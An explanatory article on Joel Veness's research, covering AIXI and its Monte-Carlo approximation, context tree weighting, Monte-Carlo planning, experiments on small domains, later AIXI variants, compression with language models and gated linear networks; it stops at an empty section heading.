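# Joel Veness: from Monte-Carlo AIXI to delusions in sequence models

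## Who Joel Veness is and the theory his work starts from

Joel Veness is an Australian computer scientist at Google DeepMind. He works on prediction, data compression and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward. He is best known for *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011), a paper from his student years that presented the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. AIXI is an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically and that no computer can run. Veness's later papers, nearly all of them joint work, are about gated linear networks (an unusual type of neural network), language models used as compressors, and an error in which a model mistakes its own actions for evidence. Prediction is central to all of these papers, and any agent in them is built on a predictor.

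### From chess engines to DeepMind

Veness came to the field through computer chess. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Joel Veness* entry lists him as author of the chess engine Bodo and links to a July 2005 forum post that called it the new Australian champion. His 2006 bachelor's thesis was on expectimax, a search method for games with dice or other chance events. It takes the value of the best option at each of the player's moves and the average value at each chance event. The same operation is central to AIXI's equation, so he had worked on half of the problem before he published anything on AIXI.

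In *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (2009), Veness, Silver and colleagues turned Bodo into Meep, a program that learned to judge positions by adjusting its quick estimates towards the results of its own deeper searches. Meep started from small random weights and trained only against itself. It then reached weak master level online against mostly human opponents.

Hutter was one of five supervisors of his 2011 doctorate at the University of New South Wales. The thesis has two independent parts. One shows how to build and analyse a very general agent with the tools of Hutter's theory. At the time, it was an open question whether that theory was useful to people who write reinforcement learning programs. The other part covers self-play learning in two-player games without chance, and its main result is Meep.

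Two postdoctoral years followed at the University of Alberta under Michael Bowling, a computer scientist who works on games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, with Veness third of the four authors, put hundreds of Atari 2600 games behind a single interface, so that researchers could tune an agent on a few games and then test it on others it had never met. (The first author, Bellemare, describes himself on his own website as the builder of the platform.)

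Veness then joined DeepMind in London. His page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists him as fifth of nineteen authors on the 2015 *Nature* paper on the deep Q-network. This agent learned to play 49 Atari games from only the pixels and the score, reaching a level comparable to that of a professional games tester.

Veness kept his connection to AIXI. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives his Google e-mail name as "aixi". The dblp list includes joint papers with Hutter from 2009 to 2025, and Catt's doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), names both as supervisors. No public statement by Veness on AI risk, safety or governance has come to light, so readers can only infer his position from his papers.

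### Agent and environment

In the theory behind those papers, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the Arcade Learning Environment, for instance, the action is one of 18 joystick and button combinations, the observation is a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, and the reward is typically the change in score. The agent must choose each action using only the history, which is the full record of past actions and percepts.

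Veness and colleagues define an environment as a rule $\rho$ that gives a probability to every sequence of percepts, for every sequence of actions:

$$\rho(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ percepts and $a_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ actions. The definition requires only that an action not change the probability of earlier percepts. The next percept may depend on the entire history, so the definition covers card games where the opponent's hand is hidden as well as board games where everything is visible.

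The actions are to the right of the bar, so an environment assigns probabilities to percepts given actions, but not to the actions themselves.

### Learning as a weighted average

The true environment is unknown to the agent. One could pick the most plausible model and act on it, but a Bayesian mixture keeps many candidates in play and averages them. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of candidate models, and give each candidate $\rho$ a starting weight $w_0^\rho$ above zero, so that the weights sum to one. The mixture, written $\xi$, then predicts the next percept $x_n$ from the history and the latest action $a_n$:

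$$\xi(x_n \mid ax_{<n}a_n) = \sum_{\rho\in\mathcal{M}} w_{n-1}^{\rho}\,\rho(x_n \mid ax_{<n}a_n)$$

The weights in that average come from Bayes' rule:

$$w_{n-1}^{\rho} = \frac{w_0^{\rho}\,\rho(x_{<n}\mid a_{<n})}{\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_0^{\nu}\,\nu(x_{<n}\mid a_{<n})}$$

Each candidate's new weight is its starting weight times the probability it gave to the percepts so far, divided by the total of these products for all candidates so that the weights sum to one again.

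Suppose an agent has a lever to pull and two candidate models. The lever pays out with probability 0.9 under model A and 0.5 under model B, and both models start with weight one half. The agent first predicts a payout with probability 0.7, the average of the two. After one payout, A's weight rises to 0.64. After three in a row, it reaches 0.85, and the predicted probability of another payout is 0.84. The agent learns through this re-weighting, without a separate training procedure.

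Only percepts move the weights. Pulling the lever shifts nothing by itself, because no candidate ever assigned a probability to the pull; the payout that follows is what counts. (A sequence model that also predicts its own actions lacks this protection, and that is where self-delusion comes in.)

Veness and colleagues adapt a proof of Hutter's to bound the mixture's prediction error. The error in each cycle is the squared difference between the true probability of each possible percept and the mixture's probability for it, summed over all percepts. If the true environment $\mu$ is among the candidates, the total error over all cycles, averaged over what $\mu$ might produce, never exceeds $-\ln w_0^{\mu}$, where $w_0^{\mu}$ is the starting weight of $\mu$. With a starting weight of one half, the bound is about 0.69 for a run of any length, so the errors must shrink towards zero. If $\mu$ is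 missing from the class, the bound gains a second term, which measures how far a candidate's predictions diverge from the truth, and the candidate with the best trade-off between starting weight and accuracy sets the limit.

The theorem holds for every sequence of actions, but it covers only the percepts that follow the actions in that sequence. A predictor that is accurate in this sense may still be badly wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so good prediction alone does not guarantee good action.

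### Solomonoff's prior

The bound is a reason to include many candidates, because leaving out the truth can forfeit the guarantee, while adding a candidate only slightly reduces the weight of the others. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, included every computable hypothesis. In Solomonoff induction, a program of length $\ell$ bits gets prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. Simpler hypotheses, which have shorter programs, therefore start with more weight, and every computable hypothesis gets a weight above zero.

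If the programs are deterministic, each one keeps its weight until it gets a percept wrong, at which point its weight permanently becomes zero.

For the agent setting, Hutter let the programs take the agent's actions as input. The error bound then becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true environment. If that description is 1,000 bits long, the predictor's summed squared error is at most about 693 over a run of any length. This is a strong result for a predictor that assumes only that its environment is computable. Its weakness is that program length depends on the machine that runs the program. Switching to another universal machine (one that can imitate any other) changes the shortest descriptions by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the size of a translator between the two. This hardly matters over an infinite run, but it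 can matter a great deal over the first thousand cycles.

### The AIXI equation

Sequential decision theory prescribes the best action for an agent that has the true probabilities of its environment. Solomonoff's theory supplies probabilities to an agent that lacks them. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, put the two together, and the result is AIXI. At time $t$, with a horizon of $m$ further cycles, it picks the action

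$$a_t^{*} = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, and $q$ is a program for it. The last sum is over every program that, when fed the actions, prints exactly the given observations $o$ and rewards $r$, which include the percepts the agent has already received and one imagined continuation of them. Each such program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so the sum is the weight of that imagined future. The agent learns because programs that contradict the past are left out of the sum. Dividing by the total weight of the programs that match the past is unnecessary, because that total is the same for every action under consideration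 and doesn't affect their ranking.

The square bracket contains the reward the agent would collect along that future. The operators to its left do the planning by expectimax, which alternates sums over the percepts the environment might send with maxima over the actions the agent might choose in reply. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the action to take next.

Because the maxima are nested, each later one comes after the percepts to its left, so the plan already allows for what the agent will have learned by then. Suppose the lever from before is next to a button that always gives a reward of 0.6. Two programs of equal weight remain; in one the lever always gives 1, and in the other it always gives 0. An agent that looks one cycle ahead presses the button, since the lever gives only 0.5 on average. With two cycles left, it pulls the lever first. Half the time it gets 1 and pulls the lever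 again, for a total of 2. The other half it gets nothing and switches to the button, for a total of 0.6. The average is 1.3, against 1.2 for pressing the button twice. AIXI therefore needs no extra rule for exploration, and it experiments exactly when doing so raises its expected total reward within the horizon.

Veness and colleagues, following Hutter, write that AIXI will rapidly learn an accurate model and then act optimally. The prediction theorem they prove supports the claim about learning, but only along the path the agent takes. The claim about acting optimally depends on Hutter's separate optimality results and on a prior under which the agent judges the right experiments worthwhile.

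### Why nobody can run it

The last sum in the equation ranges over infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without printing the next percept. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell a program that will never finish from one that is slow. A real computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimates of the weights would rise towards the true values, but it could never determine how close they were. The 2011 paper calls this "only asymptotically computable".

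Hutter proposed a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for less than time $t$ per cycle, and takes the output with the best provable guarantee. AIXI*tl* is computable but in general still useless in practice, because there are more than $10^{30}$ binary strings shorter than 100 bits, and 100 bits is a very short program.

Planning takes a lot of computation even when the model doesn't have to be learned. Bellemare and colleagues gave search programs the Atari emulator as a perfect model of each game. They calculated that searching every possible sequence of actions one second ahead, with 18 actions available at each of 60 frames, would take $18^{60}$, or about $10^{75}$, simulation steps.

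For these reasons, "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" (2011) describes AIXI as an optimality notion rather than an algorithm. AIXI defines the best possible behaviour "if computational complexity is not an issue", and the paper compares it to the minimax principle. Minimax defines the best move in chess as the one that leads to the best result if both sides play perfectly to the end of the game. No chess program computes that from the opening position. Programs search some moves deep and make an estimate where the search stops, and minimax defines the value they are estimating. Veness had written engines of this kind, so the comparison probably came easily.

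The comparison with minimax captures AIXI's role but understates the difficulty. Chess is finite, so minimax is only slow, whereas no computer could run AIXI, however fast. AIXI's behaviour also depends on a prior over possible worlds, which minimax doesn't need. The working method does carry over, because AIXI's equation separates into a search and a mixture of environment models. That mixture is itself an environment model, so a planner can use it directly. A programmer can therefore replace Solomonoff's mixture with a smaller one that a computer can evaluate, replace the full search with a partial one, and still say precisely what is lost with each substitution.

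## Monte-Carlo AIXI: an agent that learns a model and plans with it

Veness and colleagues replaced the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting (CTW), a compression method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995. They replaced the full expectimax search with ρUCT, a form of Monte-Carlo tree search that plans by sampling possible futures and growing a search tree towards the promising ones. The resulting agent, MC-AIXI, repeatedly searches with its current model, sends an action, receives a percept and updates the model.

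### Learning with context trees

CTW predicts a sequence one bit at a time. Its basic part is an estimator that only counts. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives the next bit this probability of being a 1:

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

The estimate is one half with no data and three quarters after a single 1. The added halves keep it away from 0 and 1, so one surprising bit can't permanently eliminate a model the way one wrong prediction eliminates a deterministic program in Solomonoff induction.

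One estimator can't capture a pattern, so CTW keeps a separate estimator for each context, which is the last few bits. These contexts form a tree. The root covers every case, its two children cover the cases where the last bit was 0 or 1, and the next level looks one bit further back. Each way of pruning this tree gives a different variable-length Markov model, which may look far back in some contexts and hardly at all in others. There are 458,330 such models up to depth 5, and each extra level roughly squares the number.

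CTW averages over all of them exactly, without listing them. It computes a weighted probability $P_w^n$ for each node $n$, from the bottom of the tree upwards:

$$P_w^{n} = \tfrac12 P_{kt}^{n} + \tfrac12 P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

Here $P_{kt}^{n}$ is the probability that the node's estimator gave to all the bits that followed its context, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the node's children. The first term covers the case where the tree stops at this node, and the second covers the case where it splits further. Nodes at the maximum depth $D$ can't split, so they use their estimator alone. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from root to leaf, so the work per bit is proportional to $D$.

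The two factors of one half in the recursion also act as a prior. Each choice to stop or split halves a model's weight, except at maximum depth, where splitting isn't possible. With $D=3$, the model that ignores context starts with weight 1/2, and the full tree, with its seven splits, starts with 1/128. The prior penalizes larger trees, much as Solomonoff's prior penalizes longer programs.

A tree of depth 1 allows only two models, each with an initial weight of 1/2. If the starting context is 0 and the next bits are 1, 0, 1, 0, the model without context gives the four bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/8, which multiply to 3/128. The model with one bit of context uses one estimator for the bits that follow a 0, which are 1 and 1, and another for the bits that follow a 1, which are 0 and 0. Each pair gets a probability of $1/2 \times 3/4 = 3/8$, so the product is 9/64, six times as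 much. The context model's weight therefore rises to 6/7. Since the last bit was 0, this model now gives a probability of 5/6 that the next bit is 1, while the other model gives 1/2, and the weighted average is 11/14.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" turns CTW into an environment model by encoding every action, observation and reward as bits. The program appends action bits to the history, where they serve as context for the next percept, but it never updates an estimator with them. If the example string 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 is read as action, percept, action, percept, action, only the two 1s update the estimators, and the agent's three choices of 0 do not. Both models assign the two 1s probability 3/8, so the weights stay at one half, and both predict another 1 with probability 5/6. If the last action had been 1, the context model would have no data for that context and would predict 1 with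 probability 1/2, so the mixture would predict it with probability 2/3. Because an action only determines which estimator the program uses, the agent keeps the mixture's protection against self-delusion.

The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), used a single tree for all percept bits. The 2011 agent has one tree for each bit of the percept, which keeps its predictions of, say, the first bit of an observation separate from its predictions of the last bit of a reward. It performed no worse than its predecessor and sometimes slightly better.

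### Planning by sampling

The search tree in ρUCT has a node for each imagined history, and its root is the real history so far. Each simulation has four phases.

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program picks actions by the rule below and samples percepts from the model until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds a node for the new history.
3. Simulation: it continues with random actions and sampled percepts up to the planning horizon, $m$ cycles from the root.
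4. Backpropagation: it averages the reward collected from each node onwards into that node's value estimate.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best estimate at the root. Within the tree, after an imagined history $h$, the program selects the action $a$ that maximises

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the average reward of the simulations that took $a$, scaled by the remaining horizon $m$ and the range of possible rewards, from $\alpha$ to $\beta$. The second is a bonus for less-visited actions, where $T$ counts visits. The program picks untried actions first. Suppose one action has a scaled value of 0.6 after 90 visits and another has 0.4 after 10. With $C=1$ the bonuses are about 0.23 and 0.68, so the program tries the weaker action again. With $C=0.1$ it chooses the stronger one, and the tree grows deeper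 and narrower.

The program also updates the context trees with the simulated percepts during each simulation, then reverses the updates afterwards. The agent can therefore account for what it would learn along the way when it plans, as AIXI does. As the number of simulations grows without limit, the value estimates converge to those a full expectimax search would compute from the same model.

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) applies much the same search to a problem where the agent doesn't have to learn a model. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is an environment with a hidden state that the agent sees only through imperfect observations. The paper's planner, POMCP, has a simulator of the true environment and represents its beliefs as a collection of possible hidden states. After each real action, it runs these states through the simulator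 and keeps the resulting states whose simulated observation matches the real one. If the beliefs are correct, the search converges to the optimal policy.

On a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states, POMCP averaged a return of 260 without domain knowledge, against 130 for plain random simulations with no tree. In Battleship, the tree added little. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) still describes POMCP as a widely adopted planner. Using a simulator also makes planning fast, and POMCP ran hundreds of thousands of simulations per second. MC-AIXI, which has to sample each percept bit by bit from a learned model, ran about 2,400 per second in one of its test domains. The problems and machines differed, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much a learned model slows planning.

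### The experiments

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI on eight small domains against two other agents that learn from their history. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum published in 1996, splits histories into separate states wherever doing so helps predict reward. Active-LZ, from 2010, bases its predictions on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind ZIP files. Each agent first gathered experience with an exploratory policy, then played 5,000 cycles without exploration.

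MC-AIXI matched or beat both rivals in every domain, but the comparison has some weaknesses. No public reference version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and his colleagues wrote and tuned their own, and their version was too slow for long runs. Active-LZ has no result for tic-tac-toe because it must go through every possible percept on each cycle. MC-AIXI also used more computation for each decision than agents that act directly on stored values.

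The table lists the resources MC-AIXI used to come close to optimal play. The last two columns compare ρUCT with a simpler planner that tries each first action and then acts at random, without building a tree.

| Domain | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward, ρUCT | Average reward, one-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
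| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. The agent needed 25,000 cycles to learn this, starting with no knowledge of doors or tigers. Kuhn poker took 5 million cycles, even though it has only three cards and two actions. The best possible average is only 1/18 of a chip per round, and measuring such a small edge probably takes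 many random deals.

One-step rollouts did about as well as the tree search in almost every domain. Veness and his co-authors attribute this to the modest size of the domains, where an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. The exception was Extended Tiger, in which the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand before it can open a door. A planner that assumes random actions after the first expects to stand up and then open a door at random, so it gives standing a very low value. Its average reward of −0.97 is about what an agent would get by listening forever.

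These results are better evidence for the learned model than for the planner, because seven of the eight domains barely test whether tree search works with a model the agent has learned.

The largest test was a partially observable Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states. The agent didn't know the maze layout and received 16 bits per cycle about adjacent walls, ghosts in its line of sight, nearby food and whether a power pill was active. Its score rose with both experience and search effort over 250,000 cycles. It learned to avoid walls, seek food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view.

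The ghost chasing may not have been much of a failure, since the paper lists no reward for eating a ghost (the POMCP version gave 25). The agent's trouble in corridors is consistent with its short memory. Each cycle took 26 bits and the context depth was 96, so the model could look back fewer than four cycles.

### What the guarantees cover

The prediction theorem for MC-AIXI assumes that the environment is stationary and $n$-Markov, meaning that the next percept depends only on the last $n$ cycles and the latest action, always by the same rule. If the context depth covers those cycles, the total squared prediction error grows at most with the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle shrinks towards zero. The total keeps growing because the estimators keep refining their probabilities, and each leaf of the true tree adds its own logarithmic term.

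Tiger doesn't meet this condition. Every sound since a door was last opened is evidence about the tiger's position, so no fixed $n$ is enough for exact prediction. MC-AIXI still did well there with a memory of eight to nine cycles, presumably because a good player seldom listens that many times before choosing a door. An agent can evidently do well with a model class that can't predict its environment exactly, but the theorem doesn't show when.

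A second theorem extends the result from percepts to values. For any fixed policy, the model's estimate of future reward converges to the true value, with an error bound that grows with the cube of the planning horizon. Like the general prediction bound, the theorem covers only the histories that the policy produces.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies this weakness in agents whose predictor only approximates an ideal mixture. Because a planner searches for high predicted reward, it can choose branches that training rarely covered and where the predictor overestimates reward. Suwandi bounds the error in a policy's value by the probability of entering a poorly covered branch plus a term that grows with the square root of the training error, and proves that both terms are necessary. CTW computes its own mixture exactly, so the result applies more directly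 to neural networks that approximate such a mixture than to CTW.

The theorem about optimal behaviour adds the assumption that no mistake is irreversible. Formally, some policy must be able to return to every possible stretch of $n$ cycles again and again. The average reward then approaches the best achievable as the agent's lifespan grows. Tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man meet this assumption because they restart after a loss, but an environment where a robot can destroy itself on a staircase does not.

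Veness and colleagues concede that their argument for applying this theorem to MC-AIXI "isn't completely rigorous". The proof requires a countable class of models, while CTW's estimators correspond to a continuum of possible probabilities. They argue that a fine grid of probabilities would behave similarly, which is plausible. The planning horizon seems a more serious gap, because the theorem describes an agent that plans over its whole remaining life, while the agent in the experiments planned 2 to 12 cycles ahead.

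With such a short horizon, the agent's planning gives no value to information that only becomes useful later. Veness and his colleagues therefore forced it to explore by choosing random actions at a rate that declined over time. In Tiger the rate began at 99% and was still about 36% after 10,000 cycles, so the agent learned much of its model from random behaviour. The working agent had largely lost AIXI's built-in reason to experiment, which Veness and his colleagues name as one of two main limitations.

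The other limitation is the bounded context depth. MC-AIXI performs poorly when no tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and it needs an impractical amount of experience when only a large tree does. "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" calls it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or audio. A context of 96 bits wouldn't cover one row of an Atari screen, even at one bit per pixel.

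More computing power would not remove every need for added exploration. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI is optimal on average under its prior but doesn't achieve the highest reward in every environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recalls a bad case, the "dogmatic prior" of Leike and Hutter, under which an agent strongly believes that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. Such an agent never tries the departure that would correct its belief, however far ahead it plans. One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a model at random according to the models' current weights and acts on it for a while.

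### Later approximations of AIXI

Veness and several co-authors worked on larger classes of context models between 2012 and 2014. The 2011 paper had suggested replacing the most recent bits with arbitrary yes-or-no questions about the history. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built an agent on this idea in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). A question can be about the infection rate in part of a population, for instance, so the relevant fact no longer has to lie within the last 96 bits. The agent selects useful questions from a large set, runs a generalised CTW on the answers and plans with ρUCT.

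They tested it on simulated epidemics in a network of 1,133 people, where it could use quarantine or vaccination and had 1,489 candidate questions. It outperformed two methods that build decision trees, and it learned to end epidemics. But it kept vaccinating people after further doses had stopped helping, because none of its questions could isolate that fact. The designer's choice of questions now limited the agent, as context depth had before. The agent still explored by a heuristic, taking at least 3% of its actions at random.

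The set of candidate models was still fixed once the agent had chosen its questions. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) let a human operator add models while the agent runs. A new model has no record of predictions, so their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, treats it as if it had predicted as well as the whole mixture up to that point. The model then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts reward.

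In DynamicHedgeAIXI, each model estimates an action's value under its own policy, and the agent averages these estimates instead of searching through the mixture. This takes less computation, but it can remove the incentive to experiment. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a button that always gives a reward of 0.6 and a lever that gives either always 1 or always 0. Suppose two cycles are left, and each model's policy is the best one for its own version of the lever. Pressing the button first is then worth 1.6 under one model and 1.2 under the other, an average of 1.4, while pulling the lever first averages 1.3. The agent therefore presses the button, whereas AIXI pulls the lever to find out whether it works. The button has the higher average because each estimate is calculated as if the agent will know on the next cycle whether the lever works, even if it hasn't tried it.

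Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, dropped the environment model. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but takes a random action at a small fixed rate. They prove that it eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour, provided that the candidate distributions it considers include the true distribution of its own future rewards. This condition is demanding because those rewards depend on AIQI's own future behaviour.

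A version of AIQI with CTW as the predictor outperformed MC-AIXI on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, under a computing budget that severely restricted MC-AIXI. On the grid, MC-AIXI had 40 simulations per decision instead of the original 500, and in each domain it ran for 10,000 cycles while AIQI ran for 100,000. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI can reach optimal play with far more computation, so their result is about efficiency.

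They also prove that AIQI can fail when it learns from someone else's behaviour. In their example, an episode gives a reward of 1 if the player chooses action 1 at every step, nothing if the player starts with action 1 and then deviates, and a small guaranteed reward if the player starts with any other action. In the recorded episodes, the player often starts with action 1 but rarely keeps choosing it to the end. AIQI learns from this record that starting with action 1 leads to a low reward, so it avoids doing so. An agent with an environment model could learn the rules of the game from the same record and plan to choose action 1 at every step.

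## Prediction as compression: from context trees to large language models

CTW began as a way to compress files, and it needed few changes to become the environment model of MC-AIXI because predicting and compressing are the same task. Any program that assigns probabilities to the next symbol can compress data, and any compressor implicitly assigns probabilities. In later papers on prediction, Veness and his coauthors looked for stronger predictors than CTW and scored them by log loss, which is also the size of the compressed file.

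### From probabilities to codes and back

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns a predictor into a compressor by representing a whole message as one number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability. It then keeps the share of the symbol that occurred, divides that share among the possible second symbols, and so on.

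*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) shows how to encode the string AIXI. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. The model then gives I a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. After all four letters, the interval runs from about 0.322 to 0.341. Its width, 0.019, is the probability of the whole string. The encoder sends the seven bits 0101010, because every binary fraction that starts with them lies inside this interval. The receiver runs the same model, divides the intervals in the same way and recovers each letter by checking which part contains the encoded fraction.

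Less probable messages have narrower intervals, which take more bits to specify. A message of probability $P$ has a log loss of $-\log_2 P$ bits, which is 5.7 for AIXI. Encoding it takes at most $\lceil -\log_2 P\rceil + 1$ bits, less than two bits above the log loss. This overhead applies once per message, so the compressed size of a long file depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions. Tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time take an average of 0.47 bits each with the right probabilities, but a full bit each with a predictor that always gives 50%. Developers train language models to minimise log loss, which also trains them to compress text.

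The conversion also works in the other direction. If $\ell_c(x)$ is the length in bits of the compressed version of $x$, the compressor's implied prediction is

$$\rho(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = 2^{\,\ell_c(x_{<i}) - \ell_c(x_{<i}x_i)}$$

If adding an "e" lengthens the compressed file by 2 bits and adding a "q" lengthens it by 9, then "e" is $2^7$, or 128, times as probable. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to continue a Wikipedia article and got gibberish, partly because gzip saves space by encoding repeated strings compactly, and a search one byte ahead can miss them. Veness and others had already used compressors to estimate future reward in *Compress and Control* (2015).

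Seen as compression, Solomonoff induction has a guarantee that takes two lines to prove. The mixture gives a sequence $x$ the probability $S(x)=\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}q(x)$, where $q$ ranges over all programs that make predictions. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, $2^{-\ell(q)}q(x)$. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 S(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

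The mixture therefore needs at most $\ell(q)$ more bits than program $q$ to encode a sequence of any length. If $q$ is 1,000 bits long, the mixture uses at most 1,000 extra bits over a billion symbols. The inequality holds even if no program is the true source of the data. If one is, averaging over the sequences it might produce leads to the earlier bound on squared error, $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

The right-hand side is also the length of a two-part message, in which the sender transmits the program $q$ and then the data encoded with it. The mixture's encoding of the data is never longer than the shortest message of this kind.

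The same inequality holds for other mixtures, with minus the logarithm of a model's starting weight in place of $\ell(q)$. In the earlier CTW example, the model with one bit of context encodes the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 in 2.8 bits, and the model without context takes 5.4. The equal mixture of the two takes 3.6 bits, 0.8 more than the better model. The inequality allows up to 1 bit more, because each model starts with a weight of one half.

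### Gated linear networks

A mixture can only be about as good as its best member, and CTW's members are all small Markov models. The PAQ family of compressors, known for learning quickly from little data, combined many predictors in a small neural network that learned as it processed the data. *Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019) generalised this design for machine learning.

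Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which measures the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to find each weight's share of it. In a gated linear network (GLN), every neuron predicts the final target itself and corrects its own weights. A neuron's output is

$$p_{\text{out}} = \sigma\big(w_{c(z)}\cdot\sigma^{-1}(p)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the list of predictions from the previous layer. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ turns each probability into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum back into a probability. The gate $c(z)$ selects one of the neuron's weight vectors based on the original input $z$.

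Suppose a neuron receives the predictions 0.8 and 0.6. With both weights at one half, it outputs 0.71. With both weights at 1, it outputs 0.86, which is higher than either input. A weighted average such as CTW's can't exceed its highest input, even when two predictors have independent evidence for the same outcome and the combined prediction should be higher than either.

The gates divide the input space with random planes that stay fixed during training. Each plane splits the space in two, so six planes give a neuron up to 64 regions, each with its own weight vector. Without gates, the $\sigma^{-1}$ in each layer would cancel the $\sigma$ of the layer before, and the whole stack would reduce to a single neuron.

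After each example the neuron changes only the weights it just used:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(p_{\text{out}} - x)\,\sigma^{-1}(p)$$

where $x$ is the target, 0 or 1, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the neuron above predicted 0.71, the target was 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, its weights rise from 0.5 to 0.54 and 0.51. The predictor that was more confident gains more. For given inputs, a neuron's log loss is a convex function of its active weights, so it has no poor local minimum for the updates to get stuck in. In return, a GLN gives up learned features, the intermediate descriptions of the data that backpropagation builds and that make deep networks so effective on images and language.

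Gated linear networks (GLNs) reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after one pass through the training data. Veness and colleagues also trained GLNs to predict black-and-white versions of the digits pixel by pixel, with a log loss of 79.0 nats per image, or 114 bits for 784 pixels. A receiver could decode images compressed using these predictions without a copy of the trained weights, because it can repeat the same learning steps as it decodes.

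The local updates also help against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old task as it learns a new one. Veness co-authored the 2017 paper on an earlier remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which estimates how much each weight matters to the tasks already learned and penalises changes to the important ones. The GLN paper compares the two methods on eight versions of MNIST, learned one after another, each with its pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. With one pass over each task, the GLN did better than EWC on both new and old tasks. EWC did better only when it had ten passes. Unlike the GLN, EWC also needs to be told when the task changes. An ordinary network without protection against forgetting did much worse than the GLN.

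Both networks in the comparison had 1,260 neurons, but the GLN had 64 weight vectors per neuron. That gave it about 52 million weights, compared with about 1 million in the ordinary network. Veness and colleagues attribute the result to the gates, which send differently scrambled images to different weights, so that new tasks seldom overwrite old ones. That explanation is plausible, but the mechanism needs plenty of spare weights, and the test doesn't show how a GLN would do with as many weights as the ordinary network.

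### Learning to predict from many tasks

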